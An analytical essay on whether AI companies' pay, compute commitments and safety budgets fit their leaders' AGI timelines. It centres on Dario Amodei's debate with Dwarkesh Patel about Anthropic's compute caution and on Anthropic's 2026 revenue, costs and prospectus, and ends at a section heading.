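# Do AI labs' pay, spending and AGI forecasts agree?

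## What pay, spending and forecasts can reveal about belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it, and their leaders have predicted how soon it will arrive. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how expectations about AGI spread. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

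The same companies sign contracts for compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models). They grant researchers shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. They also decide how many people and chips to assign to AI safety. All of these choices cost money, and they do not always seem to fit the companies' AGI forecasts. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that Anthropic's compute plans looked too small even for the latest date Amodei considered likely. Amodei disagreed, arguing mainly that a company that buys enough compute for AGI in one year can go bankrupt if AGI arrives a year later.

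### Stated and revealed signals

A stated signal is what a leader says about the future, and a revealed signal is what a company's financial choices suggest its managers expect. Economists have long preferred revealed signals, reasoning that people take more care with money than with talk, but both kinds are hard to interpret for AI companies.

A chief executive has good reasons to name an early date for AGI. Investors pay more for a share of a company if they expect huge returns soon, and researchers with a choice of employers want to work where AGI will be built. Missing the date does the executive little harm. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* attributes shifting timelines in part to funding cycles and competitive pressure. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that the companies have "made these big investments,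 and they have to pay off". Kersting also considered warnings about the technology's dangers part of the sales pitch, since if it is too dangerous for anyone but its maker to handle, everyone depends on the maker.

That argument may explain too much, because if optimism and alarm both count as marketing, no statement could count as sincere. In the December podcast, Altman also said that governments will need to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, which is an odd thing to ask for if his only aim is to raise money. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 back in 2011, long before the present wave of spending. An incentive to name early dates is a reason to discount them, but the people who name them may also believe them, since those who expect AGI soon are the most likely to start a company to build it.

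Spending is also an imperfect guide to what a company believes. A company may spend because a rival did or because its investors demanded growth. Or it may spend less than it wants to because lenders refuse or suppliers can't deliver the chips. Amodei estimated in February that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, which limits how much companies can buy in total, whatever they believe. Outsiders also see only part of a company's finances. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, broke down the costs of three AI companies. It used leaked projections to put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, but could not separate out staff pay.

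### Three explanations of heavy spending

A company may spend heavily on AI because its leaders expect AGI within a few years and want to be the ones who build it. They may instead expect AI to become a very large but ordinary business, like cloud computing or search, whether or not AGI arrives. Or they may have no firm view on either and fear what happens if a rival succeeds first. Most boards probably have some mixture of these reasons.

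The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. An equals sign marks a cell whose prediction matches another in the same row.

| Signal | Belief in near-term AGI | Belief in a large ordinary market | Fear of falling behind a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of pay | Very high for the few researchers who could bring the date forward (=) | Very high, because a slightly better product earns more across a huge market (=) | Very high, because each hire also weakens the rival (=) |
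| Length of pay contracts | Short, or with most of the value early, since AI may soon do the work | Long, to keep experienced staff through many generations of product (=) | Long, to stop staff from leaving for the rival (=) |
| Size of compute commitments | Very large: whatever the company can finance and suppliers can deliver (=) | Very large, in line with expected sales (=) | Very large, at least equal to the rival's (=) |
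| Duration of compute commitments | Weighted toward capacity that arrives by the expected date | Long, with capacity arriving in steps as customers sign up | Close to the rival's schedule, whatever that is |
| Safety budgets | Large and rising as the date nears, if leaders think AGI dangerous | Modest: enough for reliability, law and reputation (=) | Modest, because safety work takes people and chips away from the race (=) |

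Enormous pay packages and data centers attract the most attention, but they are the two signals that don't distinguish among the three explanations. A researcher who decides what billions of dollars' worth of chips will run is worth very high pay under any of them.

The other rows are more informative, but none is conclusive. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 may gladly accept shares that vest in 2031, because the company that built it would be worth so much by then. The length of a pay contract therefore reflects the employee's beliefs as well as the employer's. Long leases are ambiguous too, because AGI might make every existing chip more valuable, and a lab that expected this would happily sign for ten years. A leader can also sincerely expect AGI soon but spend almost nothing on safety because they think it will be harmless.

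Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, have tried to calculate how much belief the spending requires. Their 2026 paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, covers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Capital spending at the five, meaning money for long-lived assets such as data centers, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. They assume that managers do not knowingly invest at a loss, then calculate how much more productive AI capital must have become for the spending to make sense.

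In the model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to productivity. A quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so $155 billion a year of pure replacement implies a starting stock of $620 billion. Suppose productivity jumps by a factor *g*. The firms then build the stock up to *g* times its old size and afterwards replace a quarter of that larger stock every year. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they spend, in billions of dollars:

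620 × (0.25 + *g* − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × *g*)

Actual and projected spending for those years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives a *g* of about 2.7.

A factor of 2.7 in one sector is a very big jump, but it is far from AGI. With no further jumps, the model adds a total of 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter compare this with Amodei's picture of AGI, which they translate into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Those workers would add $52 trillion of annual output, about 22 times what the model's AI sector produces after 2027. Reaching that level would take roughly three more jumps of the same size. On these numbers, managers could have approved all of the spending while expecting only a large ordinary market. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion behind the estimate is also projected spending for 2026 and 2027, and none of the five firms had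 given formal guidance for 2027.

Wachter and Wachter raise two objections to their own method. First, it recovers what managers believe, and managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Second, the firms may be in a race where the winner takes most of the market, so that each invests as if it will win and their total investment exceeds what could pay off for all of them. To check the second objection, they redid the calculation firm by firm, assuming that each expects to be the only survivor. The implied jump still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this check does not cover a firm that invests out of fear, weighing its investment against the business it would lose by standing still rather than the profit it hopes to make. For a company with a search engine or a cloud division to protect, that loss could justify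 the spending even with no jump.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, treats investment in AI as an implicit forecast by people with "skin in the game". It also raises a problem of circularity. The firms that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timelines, so the claims and the spending reinforce each other and are not independent evidence.

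### Why "AGI by 2028" is not one claim

A forecast needs a clear definition of what it predicts before anyone can compare it with a budget. OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. Researchers who survey experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which in one common version means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other forecasters mean AI that matches the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. Amodei avoids the term AGI and talks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, put the number at 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Altman's "singularity", as Sanders points out, has no agreed threshold.

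A company could meet OpenAI's definition years before it met Amodei's, and both leaders could be right about their dates. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the survey's date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

A forecast date can also be a median or just a possibility. Legg's 2028 was a median, with half the probability on either side. When Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", he was giving the early end of a range. The difference matters a lot for spending. In March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at about 2028, with the middle half of the distribution running from late 2026 to 2031. Someone with exactly that view can honestly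 say "2028" and still think there is a one in four chance that AGI arrives after 2031, so a company they run would still need to be able to pay its bills in 2032.

The money also arrives some time after the AI exists. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it starts to affect the economy measurably. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Amodei told Patel that on the slow end of what he finds plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions only in 2030. Altman had expected disruption to come very quickly once GPT-4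 existed, in 2023. In August 2026 he conceded that it had not and blamed the inertia of the economy, as the French site Developpez reported in *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) calls the lag excuse "cope". It argues that companies hire skilled strangers all the time, and that AGI would be easier to bring on board than any of them because it could read a firm's entire message history in minutes. If AGI would earn trillions almost at once, it would be strange for a company that expects it in 2028 to buy compute for a much smaller business, but the same purchase would be prudent if customers needed two more years to adopt it.

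### Announcements, commitments and lead times

Amodei says a data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated, so a purchase reveals what a company expects to need one to two years later. A company that wants a new data center running in mid-2028 has to commit between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If it has ordered nothing by early 2026, that is very little evidence about what it expects to need in mid-2028, but a missing order in late 2027 would be real evidence that it doesn't expect to need a new data center by that date. Much of a company's construction spending this year follows from decisions it made a year or two ago, so that spending is best compared with what its leaders were forecasting then.

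A promise to spend is also better evidence of belief when it is harder to escape. An announcement of a giant data center commits nobody to pay for it. Guidance to investors is somewhat firmer, because shareholders punish surprises, but managers can revise it every quarter. A signed contract is much stronger evidence, especially when the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft, for example, publishes no annual forecast of its capital spending in its regulatory filings, so the 2026 figure in Wachter and Wachter's data is the midpoint of a range that analysts pieced together. But Microsoft must disclose signed leases that have not yet begun. Those grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates running into its 2031 fiscal year.

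Adding up contracts, even binding ones, can count the same belief twice. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. A lab's promise to buy and Amazon's decision to build then both reflect the lab's belief, and Amazon's decision adds only its judgment that the lab can pay.

### Reading belief from behavior

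People have confidently inferred both belief and doubt about AGI from how companies behave. According to a summary by TBPN Digest (2025), the hosts of a technology talk show ranked leaders by their faith in AGI and took rising capital spending as a sign of conviction. They placed Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, among the skeptics because Amazon builds data centers to meet demand and spends with discipline. Yet Amazon's capital spending guidance for 2026 was $200 billion, the highest of the five firms that Wachter and Wachter studied, though some of that pays for warehouses and delivery. If the amount of spending were the measure, Amazon would rank as the strongest believer of the five.

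In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* (2025), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued, by contrast, that a company about to reshape the economy would not bother with a quick profit from advertisements next to silly videos. OpenAI had just launched Sora, an app for making and scrolling through AI-generated videos, and Altman had floated erotica for adult ChatGPT users. The Independent quoted Altman's answer to this sort of complaint, which was that it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

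Altman's answer is convenient for OpenAI, but it is also sound. A video app would be evidence against belief in AGI if it took a large share of researchers and chips away from AGI work. But a lab that believed in AGI would still launch an app that took a small share and brought in cash, because the money would help pay for the next model and support the lab if AGI came late.

Patel made a more technical version of the argument in a December 2025 essay. AI labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. The usual reply is that the labs only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the rest. Patel answered that automating AI research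 doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. That is a good answer to the reply, but a lab may also teach slides because customers will pay for them next year. Such training earns its money back quickly, so it would be worth doing even for a lab that expected it to be obsolete in three years.

Others have applied the same logic to financial markets. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called the low interest rates of the time "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. Later work looked at how bond yields move when labs release new models, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the overall effect is hard to distinguish from zero once releases of openly downloadable models are included. Bond prices reflect what investors think, though, and the people who run AI companies may disagree.

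Each of these arguments relies on a single choice as evidence of belief. It is more useful to ask which beliefs would make all of a company's choices reasonable at once, given the money it could raise and the chips it could get. Suppose a lab's chief executive says "AGI by 2028", meaning a median, and expects revenue to trail the technology by two years. The lab pays a few researchers extravagantly, commits to as much compute as it could pay for and still survive if the compute weren't needed, and sells a video app on the side. These choices are consistent with the forecast, but a lab that expected only a large ordinary market might make the same ones.

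Other choices would distinguish a belief in AGI from a belief in a merely large market. If the lab committed to more compute than any ordinary business could pay for, expecting a large market would no longer explain its behavior. The remaining explanations would be belief in AGI, fear of a rival or bad judgment. If its leaders called AGI both near and dangerous but kept the safety budget flat as 2028 approached, their belief in the forecast would start to look doubtful, unless competition from a rival was so intense that they felt they had no people or chips to spare for safety.

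## Why Anthropic bought less compute than its forecast seemed to justify

Dario Amodei expects AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners within a few years, yet he has criticized other companies for buying too much compute. In a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel pressed him on whether the two positions are consistent. Amodei replied that they are, because a company can be nearly sure that AGI is coming and still not know when customers will pay for it.

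### The forecast and the challenge

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and later in the conversation at 95% or 99%. He attributed half of the 10% doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. He found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

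These statements don't fit together perfectly. If there is a 50% chance that the geniuses arrive within three years, there is also a 50% chance that they arrive after early 2029, which would leave very little time for revenue to reach the trillions before 2030. Amodei could be confident about the revenue only if he expected lesser models to earn much of it, and he did tell Patel that existing training methods were enough to generate trillions. But he also spoke of "very high conviction" that the geniuses would arrive within a few years, which sounds like much more than 50% and would justify much less financial caution than even odds do.

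Patel said that if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses, he should want the biggest data center he could get, since the market for a worker who can do everything a Nobel Prize winner does is worth trillions of dollars. Caution seemed rational to Patel for someone with "more moderate timelines". Anthropic had announced $50 billion of spending on American data centers the previous November, while Amazon alone planned to invest $200 billion in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Amodei said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some rivals, but an amount comparable to the biggest of them.

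### How a one-year error bankrupts the buyer

Amodei replied that, because of the lead time for data centers, Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would want in 2027. That required predicting its revenue at the end of 2027, which depends on when the technology arrives and how long customers take to adopt it. Amodei was fairly sure about the technology, but he said trillions in revenue could follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

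Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, and its run-rate revenue at the start of 2026 was about $10 billion. Two more years of the same growth would give:

$10 billion × 10 × 10 = $1 trillion at the end of 2027

If growth were five times a year instead, the result would be:

$10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion

Halving the growth rate cuts revenue by three quarters, because the error compounds. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. The compute bill would be the same in every case. Amodei gave the hypothetical example of a company buying $1 trillion of compute a year, which would be a $5 trillion commitment because contracts run for about five years. He said that even $800 billion in revenue would then bankrupt the company, and that no hedge could save it.

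That example is harsher than it needs to be, because a company that spends $1 trillion on compute to earn $1 trillion has no margin for error. Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of a profitable AI lab, which pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. At that ratio, a lab with $1 trillion of revenue would need about $667 billion of compute, so its revenue could fall short by a third before it lost money.

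Because growth compounds, growing 8.2 times a year instead of 10 would be enough to wipe out the one-third cushion. At five times a year, the lab would lose about $417 billion annually. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September 2026, which would cover such losses for about four months. A fairer version of Amodei's arithmetic therefore still supports his conclusion that a lab in Anthropic's position could not safely have bought enough compute for tenfold growth.

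He said Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for the full tenfold increase. It accepted the risk of turning customers away to reduce its risk of ruin. He thought some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet".

### The newsvendor rule

Economists have a standard rule for buying stock before demand is known. They call it the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Let *u* be the loss from each unit the seller should have bought but didn't, and *o* the loss from each unit left over. Let *F* be the probability that demand turns out no higher than the amount bought. One more unit avoids a loss of *u* if demand is higher than that amount, and causes a loss of *o* if it isn't. The seller should keep buying until the two balance:

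*u* × (1 − *F*) = *o* × *F*, which gives *F* = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

The rule gives the percentile of demand that the lab should buy for. In Amodei's simplified model, each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars. Each dollar of compute the lab is short therefore loses it two dollars of profit, and each idle dollar of compute wastes one dollar. The rule gives 2 / (2 + 1), so the lab should buy enough to meet demand in about 67% of cases. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* records later figures from Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to the podcaster. He said in August 2026 that a megawatt of compute cost $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. At that revenue, the rule gives the 70th to 80th percentile.

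Amodei named a very different percentile at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025. Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it was confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario", he said, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a newsletter report from the event. If this means buying only enough for the 10th percentile of demand, then *u* / (*u* + *o*) is 0.1, so *o* is nine times *u*. Anthropic would be treating one unit of compute too many as nine times as costly as one unit too few.

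With *u* at two dollars, each idle dollar of compute would have to cost the company $18. Of that, $1 is the compute itself, and the other $17 would have to be that dollar's share of the damage from bankruptcy, in which the owners lose the whole company along with the wasted chips. Someone who expects AGI might put that damage very high, because the owners would lose the most if the lab went bankrupt the year before its product became worth trillions.

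But Amodei probably meant something less extreme. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* gives a longer version of the quotation, which ends with "we think we can pay for it". He was describing how much compute Anthropic could afford in a bad year. That is a limit on debt, and it can allow far more compute than customers would use in a bad year. At the same event he said he did not know whether the next year's revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion. If $20 billion was the 10th percentile, Anthropic could commit to $20 billion of compute, ignoring staff pay and savings. At three dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, serving $20 billion of demand would take only about $7 billion of that compute. Serving $50 billion of demand would take about $17 billion, leaving very little for research.

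This reading also fits Amodei's claim in February that Anthropic could handle strong growth, which would make no sense if it had bought only enough compute for the 10th percentile of demand. The nine-to-one ratio is best taken as an upper limit on how cautious he was. Anthropic's margins determined much of the difference. Amodei said at DealBook that the size of the buffer in what he called the "cone of uncertainty" depends on them. He thought Anthropic's margins were safer than those of companies that sell mainly to consumers, because businesses are steadier customers.

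Under either reading, a plan built around the 10th percentile is weak evidence of when Amodei expects AGI. He estimated about an even chance that the geniuses would take more than three years, so the worst tenth of outcomes for 2027 included no geniuses, or at least none that customers were paying for. Someone who expected AGI in 2036 would plan for a similar bad year and set a similar limit.

### Patel's rejoinders

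Patel first disputed the idea that a lab would have to wait for customers. He argued that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or work as AI researchers and improve the next model. He said that for an actual country of human geniuses, $5 trillion of compute would be an easy purchase.

This is a strong answer to slow adoption, but it doesn't help if the AI arrives late. Amodei asked what would happen if the compute started in mid-2027 but the "country of geniuses" didn't arrive until mid-2028. For a year, the lab would be paying for the compute to run the geniuses, but they wouldn't exist yet to start the companies.

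A lender could in principle fund the lab through that year. If Amodei's forecast is right, most of a five-year contract starting in late 2027 would fall in years of trillion-dollar AI revenue, so the compute would eventually be worth having. But the lender would have to believe the forecast too. At $1 trillion a year, the bills for 2028 and 2029 alone would come to $2 trillion, and suppliers have refused deals for far less. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that for about four months suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. They changed their minds after OpenAI raised it. The size of a lab's orders therefore depends partly on what its investors believe.

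Amodei next argued that extra compute has diminishing returns. He asked whether a lab would gain much from spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

He based this on the observation that each tenfold increase in training compute improves models by roughly the same amount. Raising a research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4, which on a logarithmic scale is about 15% of a tenfold increase. Raising it from $300 billion to $1 trillion is about 52%. A lab might reasonably prefer to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

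That explains why a lab wouldn't put all of its compute into training. It is a much weaker reason to buy less compute in total, because labs also need compute to run trained models. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many geniuses, and Amodei gave no reason to think that the second million would be worth much less than the first. Patel made a similar point, saying that the returns on a genius could be high even after they diminished. To justify buying less compute for running models, Amodei has to rely on his first argument, that customers may be slow to pay.

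Patel then pointed out that even Amodei's latest dates seemed to call for $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied that he expected the amount built by the whole industry to roughly triple each year, from 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 to about 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $1–1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. He concluded that the industry was building what his forecast predicted.

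The sums are right for 2029, but they don't show what Anthropic believed. Chip and cloud companies might build that much for their own reasons even if one lab bought less. Patel tried applying the numbers to Anthropic alone, suggesting that if it also tripled its capacity each year, it might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. Amodei would not give figures but said Patel's were "too small".

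Later estimates suggest he was right. In August, Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. He also expected the world to add 50 gigawatts of compute in 2027, and said that contracts already signed gave the two labs together 40% to 50% of it. If they split that evenly, Anthropic would have at least 15 gigawatts by the end of 2027. But some of those contracts probably date from after February, when Anthropic's revenue had already jumped, so we can't infer from them how much Anthropic planned to buy at the time of the interview.

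Near the end of the exchange, Patel said Amodei's conclusion made sense, but only because a country of geniuses "is hard and there's a long way to go". He suggested that the same spending plan would suit someone who thought the world was ten years away from earning trillions from AI. Amodei replied that this was "just not my view" and repeated his forecast of trillions before 2030.

Restating a forecast does not show that spending depends on it. Patel was right that, at least over the next year or two, Anthropic's plan was consistent with both Amodei's view and the expectation of a ten-year wait. In March, after listeners complained that Patel was urging Amodei to gamble, Patel said the aim had never been to get Anthropic to buy more compute. Patel's claim was that Amodei's statements were inconsistent with one another.

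Amodei's caution about buying compute would contradict his forecast only if the forecast were nearly certain to within a year and lenders were willing to finance the compute. He claimed neither. His hunch gave roughly even odds for the next three years, and he was confident only about the next decade. His caution is harder to reconcile with his "very high conviction" about the next few years, which would justify a bigger bet than even odds would.

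### Revenue in 2026

Demand soon exceeded the plan. At a developer conference in May, Amodei said that Anthropic had prepared for anything from slight growth to tenfold annual growth. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying "and yet we saw 80x". That figure was one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. At that rate, revenue triples in three months, which matches a rise from about $10 billion at the start of the year to the $30 billion run rate that VentureBeat reported.

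The table compares run-rate revenue with the two growth paths, which both start from $10 billion on January 1 and show month-end values in billions of dollars. The February figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of public reports, and the May figure from Fortune (2026). The July figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the autumn figure from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

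| Month of 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| May | over 47 | 26 | 20 |
| July | over 65 | 38 | 26 |
| September | about 71 | 56 | 33 |
| October | about 81 | 68 | 38 |

Anthropic was still ahead of the tenfold path in October, but only because of the large lead it had built in the spring. Between the end of July and the end of October, its run rate grew at an annual pace of at most 2.4 times. The run rate rose 14% in October, much more than in either of the two months before, but a single month is an unreliable guide. As Ehsan explains, Anthropic calculates most of its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion.

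The purchase that Amodei refused to make was for the end of 2027. If Anthropic kept growing from $81 billion at its August to October pace, it would reach about $225 billion by then. If it repeated October's growth every month, it would reach about $510 billion. In either case, a company that had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute in early 2026 would be in serious trouble. Anthropic bought too little compute for 2026, but this doesn't mean it should have bought enough for tenfold growth in 2027.

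Recorded revenue may also understate demand. Anthropic can't sell compute it doesn't have, so some of the slowdown may come from the shortage. If so, the projections for 2027 are too low. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand with the infrastructure it had and had turned to Elon Musk, a rival, for more compute.

### The price of late compute

Dylan Patel had predicted in March that Anthropic's caution would prove expensive. He said Anthropic had "screwed the pooch" compared with OpenAI, which had signed enormous contracts early and would have far more compute of its own by the end of the year. Anthropic would have to rent from companies it had previously avoided, or share revenue with cloud companies that ran its models. He knew of AI labs that had agreed to rent H100s, an older Nvidia chip, for two or three years at as much as $2.40 an hour each, when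 the chip cost about $1.40 an hour to run. He still expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts, well above its original plan and only a little below OpenAI.

The cost appeared in Anthropic's third-quarter results. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed two main costs in its amended prospectus, which is quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $5.0 billion for short-term compute, which it said was much more expensive than similar capacity on multi-year contracts. The other was $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

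The $5.0 billion is Anthropic's total spending on short-term compute, and it would have spent most of that even if it had ordered early. A premium of just 13% over the long-term price would account for the entire operating loss. The donation charges would also account for it, since Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without them. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. On revenue of $17 billion, that drop is worth about $0.7 billion, which is a rough estimate of what buying late cost, because price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

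The short-term compute bill was equal to about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the quarter, which was $9.9 billion according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Revenue was 1.72 times that expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss doesn't fit how Amodei explained profit to Patel in February. He said a lab profits when it underestimates demand, because paying customers use compute meant for research, and loses money when it overestimates demand and has compute to spare. The second quarter followed that pattern, but in the third Anthropic lost money partly because it had underestimated demand and then paid extra to catch up.

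Late buying also changes the newsvendor calculation. The calculation above was for a lab that loses the sale when it runs short of compute. A lab that can rent more at the last minute loses only the premium. If late compute costs 20% extra and idle compute is worthless, *u* is 0.2 for each dollar of compute, *o* is 1, and the rule gives 0.2 / 1.2, or about the 17th percentile of demand. With a 50% premium, it gives the 33rd. With an 11% premium, it would be sensible to buy for only the 10th percentile, even if bankruptcy were no worse than any other loss. A lab could follow this rule while fully expecting AGI, as long as it also expected to find compute when it needed it.

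InterCapital, an investment firm, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Whether or not Anthropic counts this contract among its short-term commitments, it is close to the hedge that Amodei had said did not exist. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could get out of a potential $45 billion commitment within three months. But SpaceX could also take the chips back when Anthropic needed them most.

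A lab can also find spare compute only if another company has built more than it can use. If every lab had been as careful as Anthropic, there might have been very little left to rent in 2026. A lab that had bought too much could probably have resold it at a profit that year, because compute was scarce. But if demand for AI fell short everywhere, other labs would be selling too, and prices would drop just when an overcommitted lab most needed the money.

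Anthropic's caution therefore cost it perhaps $0.7 billion in one quarter of 2026, plus whatever it lost from customers it couldn't serve. That is much less than the losses in Amodei's bankruptcy examples. We can't tell from this whether the caution was wise, because 2026 was only one year, and a good one for sales. A company that prepares for a bad year should expect to run short of compute in most years. The shortage also isn't a test of the plan that Patel and Amodei were arguing about, because, given the lead times, Anthropic must have arranged most of its long-term compute for 2026 in 2024 and 2025, when its run-rate revenue was between about $100 million and $10 billion.

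The shortage is even weaker evidence of whether Amodei believes his own forecast. Revenue can grow eightyfold on an annualized basis because programmers like a product, whether or not a country of geniuses is on the way. The commitments Anthropic made after it ran short are more informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company had about $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute. If Amodei still wants to be able to pay in a 10th-percentile scenario, either those contracts are easier to leave than they look, or he now expects far more revenue in a bad year than he did in December 2025.

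## What Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus

Anthropic published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The company itself planned to sell 801 million shares, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

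Before the prospectus, most of what outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances came from leaks, interviews and estimates. The prospectus puts its staff costs, compute contracts and expectations about AI in one document, and Anthropic can be sued over all of them.

### Legal liability and defensive warnings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was false or misleading about anything important when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can also sue the directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. Congress gave listed companies some protection for their forecasts but excluded first-time offerings. The Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that a company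 can also be liable for stating an opinion it does not sincerely hold, or one that is misleading because the company left out facts.

The same law encourages companies to overstate their risks. Investors sue over dangers a company failed to mention, and hardly ever over dangers it described that never came about. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything that might go wrong, so a statement that something "may" happen is weak evidence of how likely the managers think it is. A figure for signed contracts is much better evidence. So is a statement that something has already happened, because courts have found it misleading to present a known event as a possibility.

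Shareholder pressure is also less likely to explain Anthropic's spending than most companies' spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity organized by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Buyers of the shares won't be able to force the company to spend more than its leaders want, although lenders and suppliers can still keep its spending below that level.

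### $900.9 billion over 19 years

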